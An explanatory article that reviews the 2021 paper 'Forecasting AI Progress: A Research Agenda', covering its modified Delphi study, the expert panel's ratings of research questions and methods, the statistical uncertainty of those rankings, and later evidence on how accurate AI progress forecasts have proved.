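# "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" (Gruetzemacher and coauthors, 2021): the Delphi study, its findings and its later use

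## Why the study was done and how the experts were consulted

"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" is a paper on how to study the future development of artificial intelligence. Ross Gruetzemacher of Auburn University wrote it with Florian Dorner, Niko Bernaola-Alvarez, Charlie Giattino and David Manheim, who worked at universities in Berlin, Madrid, Oxford and Haifa. They asked a small panel of experts which questions researchers should tackle first in studying AI progress and which methods they should use. They then used the answers to draw up a list of suggested projects, without making any forecasts of their own.

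The paper exists in two versions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) is a manuscript with four appendices that sets out the method and the scores. The final version, *Forecasting AI progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in September 2021. In the first abstract, the authors wrote that no published document gave an "objective" overview of the field. They changed "objective" to "balanced" in the journal version, a more modest term for a project based on the opinions of at most fifteen people.

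### The state of AI forecasting in 2020

"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" argues that governments and large organisations can plan for AI if they know roughly what it will be able to do, and when. The same knowledge can help researchers working on AI safety, or on the laws and institutions that should govern AI, decide which problems need solving first.

In 2020 the existing AI forecasts were of little use for planning. People had been forecasting AI progress since the field began. Attendees at its founding conference at Dartmouth answered a poll about future progress, and in 1973 Donald Michie reported a survey taken after a lecture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys since 2006. These forecasts were usually about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the ability to do every task as well as people. No metric tracks how close AI is to that target, so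 nobody can check the forecasts along the way. Some researchers had extrapolated narrower trends, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, and some analysis circulated only in shared online documents that outsiders never saw. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, nobody had published a list of priorities for AI forecasting research.

Surveys have since become more regular. LEAP, the panel behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters every month on subjects from robotics to security.

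Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought AI was harder to forecast than most technologies. Researchers disagree about how to define and measure intelligence, even in people. AI is also a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and each of its subfields could transform society on its own. Unlike a forecaster of battery prices, a forecaster of AI first has to choose an area, such as self-driving cars, synthetic media or personalised medicine, and then find something in it to measure.

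### Statistical, judgmental and hybrid methods

Statistical methods fit a model to data. The simplest is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster takes an indicator (a variable with a record over time) and extends its line into the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' favourite example is chess, where players have Elo ratings that rise and fall with their results against other rated players. They report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook. Russell and Norvig extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him.

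The example is a little too neat. Researchers at the nonprofit AI Impacts point out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that winning a match does not prove a higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. If those records are accurate, the prediction got the year of the match right but was nine years early about the rating, which is what the line measured. The trend also had a regular underlying cause. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, credited the machines' improvement to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. Few other AI skills have been measured on one scale for so long.

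Judgmental methods use people's opinions. They include interviews, surveys, prediction markets (where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens) and forecasting tournaments (where organisers score entrants on their accuracy). Hybrid methods combine judgment with statistical methods. A hybrid forecast for chess might have extended the trend in ratings, then let experts adjust the predicted date to account for the specialised hardware that engineers were building.

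### The Delphi technique

Delphi is a method for combining experts' judgments into a group answer without face-to-face debate. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Air Force in the late 1940s and early 1950s, mainly to improve social and technological forecasts. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dated its central step to 1953, when he and his colleague Olaf Helmer began showing panel members a controlled summary of the group's answers and then questioning them again.

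Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the classical Delphi procedure in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Panel members first suggest issues in reply to open questions. The organisers turn these suggestions into a closed questionnaire, which each member answers alone, giving reasons. Members then see their own answers beside an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers. The organisers repeat this step at least once, then report an average and a measure of spread.

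Anonymity is meant to keep loud or eminent people from dominating the group. Dalkey noted that the person who talks most heavily influences a discussion, and that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. When the answer is a number, the statistical summary is useful because the group's median is at least as close to the truth as the answers of at least half the panel, however those answers are distributed. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median, which is at least half the panel, is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the truth lies below.

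Researchers have tested whether Delphi's repeated rounds improve a group's estimates. In 1968 Dalkey's team ran ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30, and collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse and anonymous feedback made it better. Rowe and Wright later reviewed the studies of Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Many of these compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers the researcher pools. The Delphi groups did better in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of consulting a group, and they warned that laboratory versions differ a good deal from the original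 idea.

Researchers in many fields have used the Delphi technique to decide what to study next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite agendas for acute kidney injury, colorectal surgery, art therapy, school counselling and school nursing. The evidence on accuracy applies only loosely to these studies, because questions about research priorities, unlike Dalkey's, have no right answers. In such studies, repeated rounds can show whether informed people come to agree once they have seen each other's views.

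### How the study ran

Gruetzemacher and colleagues adapted the Delphi technique and called their version a "customized Delphi process". They looked for people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and added two who used workshops or scenario planning to explore the future of AI. Experts were scarce, and the list had 32 names. Six people replied to the first email and nine more after a reminder. The resulting panel of fifteen had five members from academia, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government.

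The first questionnaire had four open questions, with no limit on the length of the answers:

1. Is forecasting AI progress a well-defined research topic, or could it be, and why?
2. Which questions should researchers in the area put first?
3. Which methods should they use to answer them?
4. Which relevant topics are important but neglected, and why?

Four facilitators then merged duplicates, grouped similar questions into clusters and shortened the wording. They ordered the clusters by how many answers touched on each, then rearranged them slightly to put related clusters together. They dropped no questions, but acknowledged that the paraphrasing lost nuance. In their summary for the panel, they reported general agreement that the topic was, or could become, a well-defined field. They also reported that roughly 60% of the suggested methods were statistical, 25% judgmental and 15% hybrid.

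The researchers then put the summary and the lists into a shared online document, where panel members could anonymously suggest changes and discuss disagreements. They describe this step as novel, and they made it optional because they feared that people would drop out. The panel left only two minor comments, which may mean that members were content with the lists or merely that they were busy.

In the second round, participants received a spreadsheet and scored each item from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility. The sheet listed 38 questions and 29 methods, so a complete response contained 134 scores. Participants could leave cells blank, and many did, which weakens the ranking considerably. Twelve of the fifteen participants finished, five within five days and seven more after a reminder. Nobody scored the question at the top of the list, "What are the most important forecasting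 targets?", because the facilitators left it out by mistake when copying the list.

### One round of scores

The study stopped one step short of the classical Delphi procedure. The panel suggested topics and then rated them, but the organisers never sent the ratings back or asked anyone to reconsider, so a participant who gave a question a 2 could not see that most others had given it a 5. Participants could see which topics had come up most often and which kinds of method their colleagues favoured, and this may have influenced their scores.

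*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline developed through a three-round Delphi that 91 Delphi specialists began and 56 finished. The paper lists five typical traits of the technique. The 2020 study has four of them: anonymity, at least two rounds, a standard questionnaire and descriptive statistics. It only partly meets the fifth, that experts see the results of the previous round and can revise their judgments, because participants could amend the list but not their scores. A 2006 study that set an agenda for school nursing in Florida, one of the models for the 2020 study, went further by having participants rank the topics over two rounds after identifying them.

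The study collected the experts' priorities without testing whether they would converge. A wide spread of scores on a question might reflect a real dispute that no amount of feedback would settle, or a misunderstanding that one exchange would have cleared up. The results include a likely misunderstanding. The panel gave one of its lowest importance scores to the question of how to build a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, yet it placed a closely related method, combining measures to compare machines with people, near the top. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect the wording was responsible. In a classical Delphi, the participants would have had to explain their scores, and somebody would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

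Leaving out the second rating had some advantages, though. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that extra rounds drive people away and can produce "forced consensus", in which dissenters give in just to finish. A panel that had already shrunk from fifteen to twelve could not spare many more. Scores that people give independently are also legitimate data, though of a simpler kind, since they come from an opinion survey whose respondents wrote the questions.

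The paper does well on several of the 38 items in DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline for Delphi studies in health and social science. The authors print the questionnaire, give the numbers invited and taking part, and explain how they changed the technique. They do not state a rule for when to stop or define consensus. Their "strong consensus" on the importance of one question means that seven of the nine people who scored it gave it a 4 or a 5. These omissions should not count heavily against the paper, since the guideline came out four years after the manuscript and addresses other fields. Even in health and social science, no reporting standard for Delphi studies has yet been widely adopted, according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*.

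### Who took part and who did not

Any Delphi result depends on who sits on the panel. The authors compared the people who took part with those who never replied, a comparison that many Delphi studies don't include.

| | Took part | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 7 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Industry | 4 | 4 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 17 |
| Had published on the topic | 10 | 17 |
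| Median citations of those who had published | 1,195 | 2,088 |

The respondents and non-respondents had broadly similar employers but different publication records. All five invited experts who had not published on the topic took part, compared with only 10 of the 27 who had. If publishing had nothing to do with accepting, the chance that all five would be among the 15 participants would be about 1.5%. That figure deserves some caution, because one can always find an odd pattern by looking through a small table, but it supports the authors' interpretation that practitioners were overrepresented.

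The five had built forecasting platforms such as prediction markets and took an active part in efforts to forecast AI. People with that experience know things about running a forecast that are seldom published in journals. Six of the seventeen absentees, by contrast, were not known to be working on AI forecasting at the time. The scores give no sign that the platform builders favoured their own tools, since the panel rated both prediction markets and forecasting tournaments as less important than the average method. However, the authors did not break the scores down by type of participant, so readers cannot tell how the five voted.

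Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that self-selection probably affected the results. They respond that the sample was "generally representative" of the people they invited, that the published work of those who didn't take part gives no reason to expect different broad trends, and that some bias is acceptable in an exploratory study. The first two points are plausible, but they concern only the 32 invitees, who may not have represented the field. The paper gives the criteria for choosing them but doesn't describe the search. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, the researchers mentioned that most of the fifteen participants belonged to that forum's community, which has long been concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters from that community may well put more weight on distant, transformative AI than, say, labour economists would.

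The selection criteria also favoured people who make or study forecasts over people who use them. Both government invitees, one from the United States and one from the European Union, took part. They were the only panel members from the governments whose decisions the authors hoped to inform.

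## What the experts ranked highest and how firm the ranking is

In the first round, the panel most often suggested studying the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and talent, and its outputs, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). Gruetzemacher and colleagues called these inputs and outputs the "AI production function". In the second round, the questions rated most important were about whether forecasts are accurate and whether anyone can act on them.

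### The top questions

The table shows the eleven questions with the highest average importance on a scale from 1 to 5, including two that tied for tenth place. A forecasting target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about. Validating a forecast means checking its accuracy, either against the outcome or against evidence that arrives before the outcome is known.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
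|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions and targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and most effective | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How to assess the quality of a metric's or benchmark's signal | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |
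| Which forecasts could do harm if published, and how to guard them | 4.17 | 3.99 |
| How effective existing methods are at forecasting technology | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| How to forecast which human tasks machines can take over | 4.12 | 3.36 |
| How to break abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast | 4.11 | 3.64 |
| What the most probable AI development scenarios are | 4.11 | 2.86 |
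| *Average of all questions* | 3.83 | 3.35 |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues made validation their highest priority. Few proper AI forecasts had come due by 2020, so researchers had little evidence about which methods to trust and had to rely on the record of technological forecasting in general. They also called validation the "most feasible" question, although seven other questions were rated more feasible in their own scores. Validation does come first when the two scores are added together, narrowly ahead of how to aggregate and report metrics (4.09 and 4.31), and that may be what they meant.

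The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be has the widest gap between the two scores. The panel gave it 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility of any question. Many of AI's largest effects may be far off, so it would be valuable to know how much to trust distant forecasts. But testing a new forecast means waiting until the date it covers, and most of the old long-term forecasts that could be checked today were too vague to score. The questionnaire also left "long term" and "effective" undefined. The authors later defined long term as more than five years and effectiveness as a combination of accuracy and precision, but participants may have had quite different meanings in mind when they gave their scores.

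AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level, had dominated earlier surveys. They came second on the facilitators' list, which put popular topics first. Yet the question "What are the implications of timelines?" scored only 3.68 for importance, below the average. The word "implications" may have been too vague. The panel rated one practical use of forecasts, identifying and reducing risks, higher for importance (4.04) but gave it only 2.88 for feasibility.

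### The top methods

The 29 methods received fewer ratings than the questions did. The table lists the five methods rated most important, followed by three well-known judgmental methods.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Combining measures to compare machines with people | 4.20 | 3.60 | 5 |
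| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| *Average of all methods* | 3.64 | 3.88 | |

Hybrid methods ranked first among the methods, although they made up only a small share of the first-round suggestions. Their top place depends on the ratings of about half a dozen people, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues are inconsistent about the exact number. It is six for importance and five for feasibility in the table of scores, five in the appendix, and two in a footnote. Two cannot be right, because the table reports an average importance of 4.52 and a median of 5, and the average and median of two numbers are always equal.

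Identifying clear targets ranked second, though Gruetzemacher and coauthors concede that it is more a part of any forecasting exercise than a method. They also urge newcomers to start with literature reviews, which they call the most feasible method, although their own table gives a higher feasibility score to expert adjustment, in which experts amend a model's forecast (4.60 against 4.43).

The low scores for prediction markets and forecasting tournaments seem at odds with the high score for finding out how well existing methods work, a question whose wording included prediction markets as an example. Perhaps participants wanted evidence about such methods before relying on them. They also disagreed about prediction markets more than about any other method that at least five people rated. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 1.59, which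 is large for a five-point scale. The average of 3.18 therefore reflects a mix of enthusiasts and sceptics more than a shared lukewarm view.

### Whether statistical methods are more promising

The journal abstract keeps the manuscript's conclusion that statistical methods "seem more promising", though judgmental ones can usefully supplement them. The first round supports this, since most of the suggestions were statistical, but the scores are more mixed. The averages below leave out three entries whose scores are close to meaningless because only two people rated them. For the feasibility of "statistical forecasting techniques" in general, for example, one person gave a 1 and the other a 5.

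| | Number of methods | Average importance | Range of importance | Average feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 9 | 3.88 | 3.59 to 4.20 | 3.83 |
| Judgmental | 13 | 3.49 | 2.79 to 4.29 | 3.98 |

The panel thought statistical methods were more important but judgmental methods were slightly easier to carry out. Calling statistical methods "more promising" is therefore fair only if "promising" refers to importance alone and not to ease.

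Four judgmental methods account for much of the difference in importance: calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy (2.79), role-play games (2.91), forecasting tournaments (2.99) and prediction markets (3.18). Without them, the judgmental average rises to 3.72 and the gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.16. Removing the lowest scores from the lower-rated group always narrows the gap, but three of these four methods share an approach, training or rewarding people for accurate forecasts, and the panel doubted that approach most. The panel gave above-average scores to the Delphi technique, expert adjustment and exercises in which one team challenges another's plans.

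The division between the groups is also unclear. The facilitators listed expert adjustment as judgmental, but it starts from a statistical model and could equally count as hybrid. When the panel scored questions instead of methods, all four questions about how to model AI progress fell below the average for importance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took this as a possible sign that experts disagreed about the use of models.

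The authors doubted the low scores for expert judgment. They cited Philip Tetlock, a leading forecasting researcher, who had criticised expert judgment and scenario analysis at length in his books but had come to support their use for AI. Tetlock had found that people forecast better when they revise their beliefs in light of new information, so the authors argued that his change of mind deserved extra weight. This is weak support, because it adds one more opinion to a dozen others and no evidence of the methods' accuracy.

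### How much the differences in score mean

Only a few people scored each item, so another group of similar experts would have produced somewhat different averages. The standard error estimates how much the averages would vary between groups. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, describes it as the spread of the averages if a study were repeated many times with fresh samples. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people.

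Eight people rated the importance of validating forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the standard error is 0.74/√8, or 0.26. Eleven people rated the importance of breaking AI technologies into easier targets, which tied for tenth, with a standard deviation of 0.70. The standard error there is 0.70/√11, or 0.21. For the difference between two averages, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

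√(0.26² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.34

Validation scored 4.62 and the question in tenth place scored 4.11. The gap of 0.51 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and by the usual rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. But validation scored 0.79 points above the average question, or about three of its own standard errors, so the panel clearly thought it more important than average.

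This calculation treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although many of the same people supplied both. If people who score one item generously also score others generously, the difference between two items is less uncertain than the formula implies. For example, if all eight people who rated validation also rated the question in tenth place, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. The paper doesn't report the correlations, so readers can't calculate the actual figure.

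*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn comparisons like this into a range of plausible ranks for an item, by counting how many other items are clearly above it and how many are clearly below. No question is above validation. With a cutoff of two standard errors, and again treating the ratings as independent, validation is clearly above 17 of the other 37 questions, so a much larger group of similar experts might put it anywhere from 1st to 21st. The *csranks* method uses a stricter cutoff, because with so many comparisons a few will look clear by luck. At three standard errors, validation is clearly above only three questions, and the range runs from 1st to 35th. These ranges are probably too wide, given the overlap in raters, and the lower places are unlikely, but the exact order still means little.

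Other differences between scores are also uncertain. The implications of timelines scored less than half a standard error below the average, so the panel may not have thought the subject less important than most. Among the methods, extrapolation scored about 2.2 standard errors above forecasting tournaments but only 1.4 above prediction markets, because opinions on markets varied widely.

Researchers have measured the effect of panel size by drawing small random groups from large panels and comparing their results with the full panel's. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used 91 people's scores for 205 ideas for research on newborn health. Random groups of 15 typically picked 12 of the full panel's top 20 ideas, compared with about two expected by chance. Groups of 55 picked 15, and larger groups did little better. Manyara, Purvis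 and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, did the same with three large surveys in health research. On average, groups of 20 matched the full panel's median rating on 68% of items, and reaching 80% took 60 to 80 people.

About nine people rated the importance of a typical question in the AI study, fewer than the smallest groups in either analysis. If experts on AI forecasting behave at all like health researchers, a larger panel would probably keep most of the top questions, replace several and change the order.

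### Blank cells

Standard errors are reliable only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Participants left blank about a quarter of the importance scores for questions and about half of those for methods. Each average therefore comes from a slightly different group, and it can rise or fall depending on whether strict or lenient raters skipped the item. Four of the twelve participants did not score the importance of validation. If each had given it a 3, its average would have been 4.08, too low for the top eleven.

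Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted partial answers to keep people from dropping out, and they thought the 80% response rate in the second round justified this. They tried to correct for the missing scores but found their attempts insufficient because they could not know why people had skipped an item, so they recommended only a few priorities. They also asked readers not to dismiss low-scoring items, because at least one expert had proposed each of them as a priority.

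The question about the most important forecasting targets was missing from the scoring sheet, but it would probably have scored well. The three narrower questions grouped under it scored 4.00, 4.11 and 4.48, all above average. Seven other groups had a lead question and narrower ones, and in five of them the lead question scored higher than the average of the narrower ones. Gruetzemacher and coauthors acknowledged that they couldn't tell how the panel would have scored the missing question, but still placed it first in their agenda.

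### The order, scale and wording of the items

All participants saw the questions in the same order. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, found that order can matter a good deal. Their Delphi survey asked which outcomes to measure in trials of surgery for oesophageal cancer, and they randomly gave participants one of two question orders. The typical patient rated 66% of the patient-reported outcomes essential when these came first, and 90% when they came after the clinical ones. More than a quarter of the 68 items would have been kept for the next round under one order but not the other.

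The AI study shows no obvious sign that questions scored higher for appearing early. Questions in the first five groups averaged 3.77 for importance and those in later groups averaged 3.87, and the two highest-scoring questions were in the eighth and ninth groups. Only a random order could have ruled out subtler effects, such as people scoring each question by comparison with the one before.

Participants also rated each item separately, so they never had to choose between two things they valued. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, tested whether this matters. They randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians either to rate or to rank 41 proposals for improving heart care. Both groups ended up with the same top six priorities, in slightly different orders, but their lists differed from the seventh priority down. Unlike the AI panel, these participants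 had a further round with feedback. If the result carries over to the AI study, using ratings probably had little effect on which questions came top and more effect on those lower down. Ranking 38 questions at once would also have been hard work, and most of the people who dropped out of the heart-care study were in the ranking group.

Wording is harder to rule out as a cause of odd results. The panel rated the importance of developing a discipline like psychometrics (the measurement of human mental abilities) for AI at 3.00, but rated the closely related method of combining measures to compare machines with people at 4.20. The gap is about two standard errors, so chance might explain part of it, especially since the pair was singled out only because its scores are so far apart.

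The question rated most feasible, "How do we aggregate and report metrics?", is also ambiguous. It could mean combining benchmark results into an index, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues explained its high score by citing research on combining people's predictions, a different task that forecasters already knew how to do.

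## The research the authors proposed and what has been learned since

Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the panel's ratings with their own knowledge of the field, filled the gaps they saw and suggested research projects under each heading. The ratings alone were too general to define projects. For example, a high rating for validation shows that the subject matters, but not which forecasts to check or how.

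"Forecasting AI Progress" draws heavily on Gruetzemacher's earlier work, which it suggests as the starting point for hybrid methods, for building scenarios and for modelling sudden jumps in progress. It also favours "holistic" forecasting frameworks, which combine several methods, and names only two, one by Gruetzemacher and one by Tetlock. The authors acknowledged that nobody had tried either in practice and recommended studies to test whether they work. Later researchers took up many of the agenda's questions, though not necessarily because of it.

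### Checking forecasts against outcomes

The authors proposed accuracy studies lasting five to ten years, preferably with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. These studies would show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts extend further into the future, and would give researchers a group of forecasters with a known record. In 2020 the evidence came from other subjects and was mixed. Tetlock had put the limit for geopolitical forecasts at roughly five years, while Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had held for nearly fifty.

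They also wanted researchers to apply different methods to the same forecasting targets. In one version that would need few resources, PhD students in AI would hold a Delphi study on questions already open on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and researchers would compare the two sets of forecasts. The authors suggested students because experts were scarce and might be less willing to join another study after a badly run one.

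The outcomes of many forecasts of AI progress are now known. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored predictions from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25, so the researchers did only a little better than that. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of performance on four benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%.

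The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned a larger set of questions in 2019 and put the same questions to two platforms, Metaculus and Hypermind. This allowed the kind of comparison the agenda called for, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed only the Metaculus forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to the long study the authors had in mind. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make forecasts for dates from a few years ahead to 2100. Three years later, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY tests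 the understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated how cheap clean hydrogen would become and how fast the capture of carbon dioxide from the air would grow, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.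 Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favors simple rules, but the result is consistent with the panel's high opinion of extrapolation.

People who expected faster progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. In the table, a score of 1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, matches human experts.

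| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers updated the reference numbers several weeks after releasing the survey. The forecasters were further off about AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important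 problem, roughly three times the actual share.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported the first three waves of LEAP, the monthly survey of experts and skilled forecasters. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

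The fourth wave, in late 2025, included the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 problems and the model had solved five, which makes the miss less dramatic than it sounds.

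Most of these errors were underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Some forecasters outside those companies also expected too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

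The panel's list of methods did not include forecasting by AI systems themselves. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that these systems trailed a team of professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points, a statistically insignificant gap, in summer 2026.

### Whether near-term accuracy can validate long-term forecasts

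Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term results could show which long-term forecasts to trust. If they could, researchers would learn within a year or two whose forecasts for 2050 deserved attention. The evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later.

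One likely reason is that two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Both may expect rapid gains, but one may think machines will still take decades to replace most workers, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs, while the other thinks replacement is close. No benchmark result would show which of them is right, although figures on revenue or employment might.

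The next batch of tournament questions can be scored in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made, and will directly test medium-range accuracy. Longer-range forecasts will remain unscored for some time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the median expert gives an 80% chance that AI will outperform highly skilled professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations this century, with a central estimate of 2050 if it does.

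### Forecasting a benchmark score

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested an experiment with SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, to show how researchers could break a hard forecast into easier parts. A researcher would predict the best score on a date such as 1 January 2021 from the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the largest trained model and the size in gigabytes of the largest cleaned dataset. The researcher could work out how past scores had varied with these two indicators, project each indicator to the target date and calculate the score.

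In the first week of January 2021, a system built on Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, just above the human baseline of 89.8. The size of the largest model would have been a poor guide to that result. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, had 175 billion but scored only 71.8 because its makers gave it a few worked examples instead of training it on the benchmark's tasks. The leading systems were also so close to the maximum score that SuperGLUE could measure little further progress.

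The authors knew that choosing an indicator was the hard part of extrapolation. They noted that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as computing power grows, but that nobody knew how well a model with a given error would do useful tasks, where progress is often uneven. They proposed a public repository of all suggested indicators, including social ones. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the 2025 survey, whose participants probably did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

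### Item response theory

Item response theory, a family of models that psychologists use to analyse exams, offers a way to follow progress from one benchmark to the next. In a common version, the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. Chess ratings use a similar curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.

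Suppose one AI model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. For simplicity, let a be 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0, and treat each score as a probability. The first score implies that the model's ability is 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. The second implies that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2, because 1/(1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27. If a newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its ability is 2, so the formula predicts that it would score 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, on the easy one.

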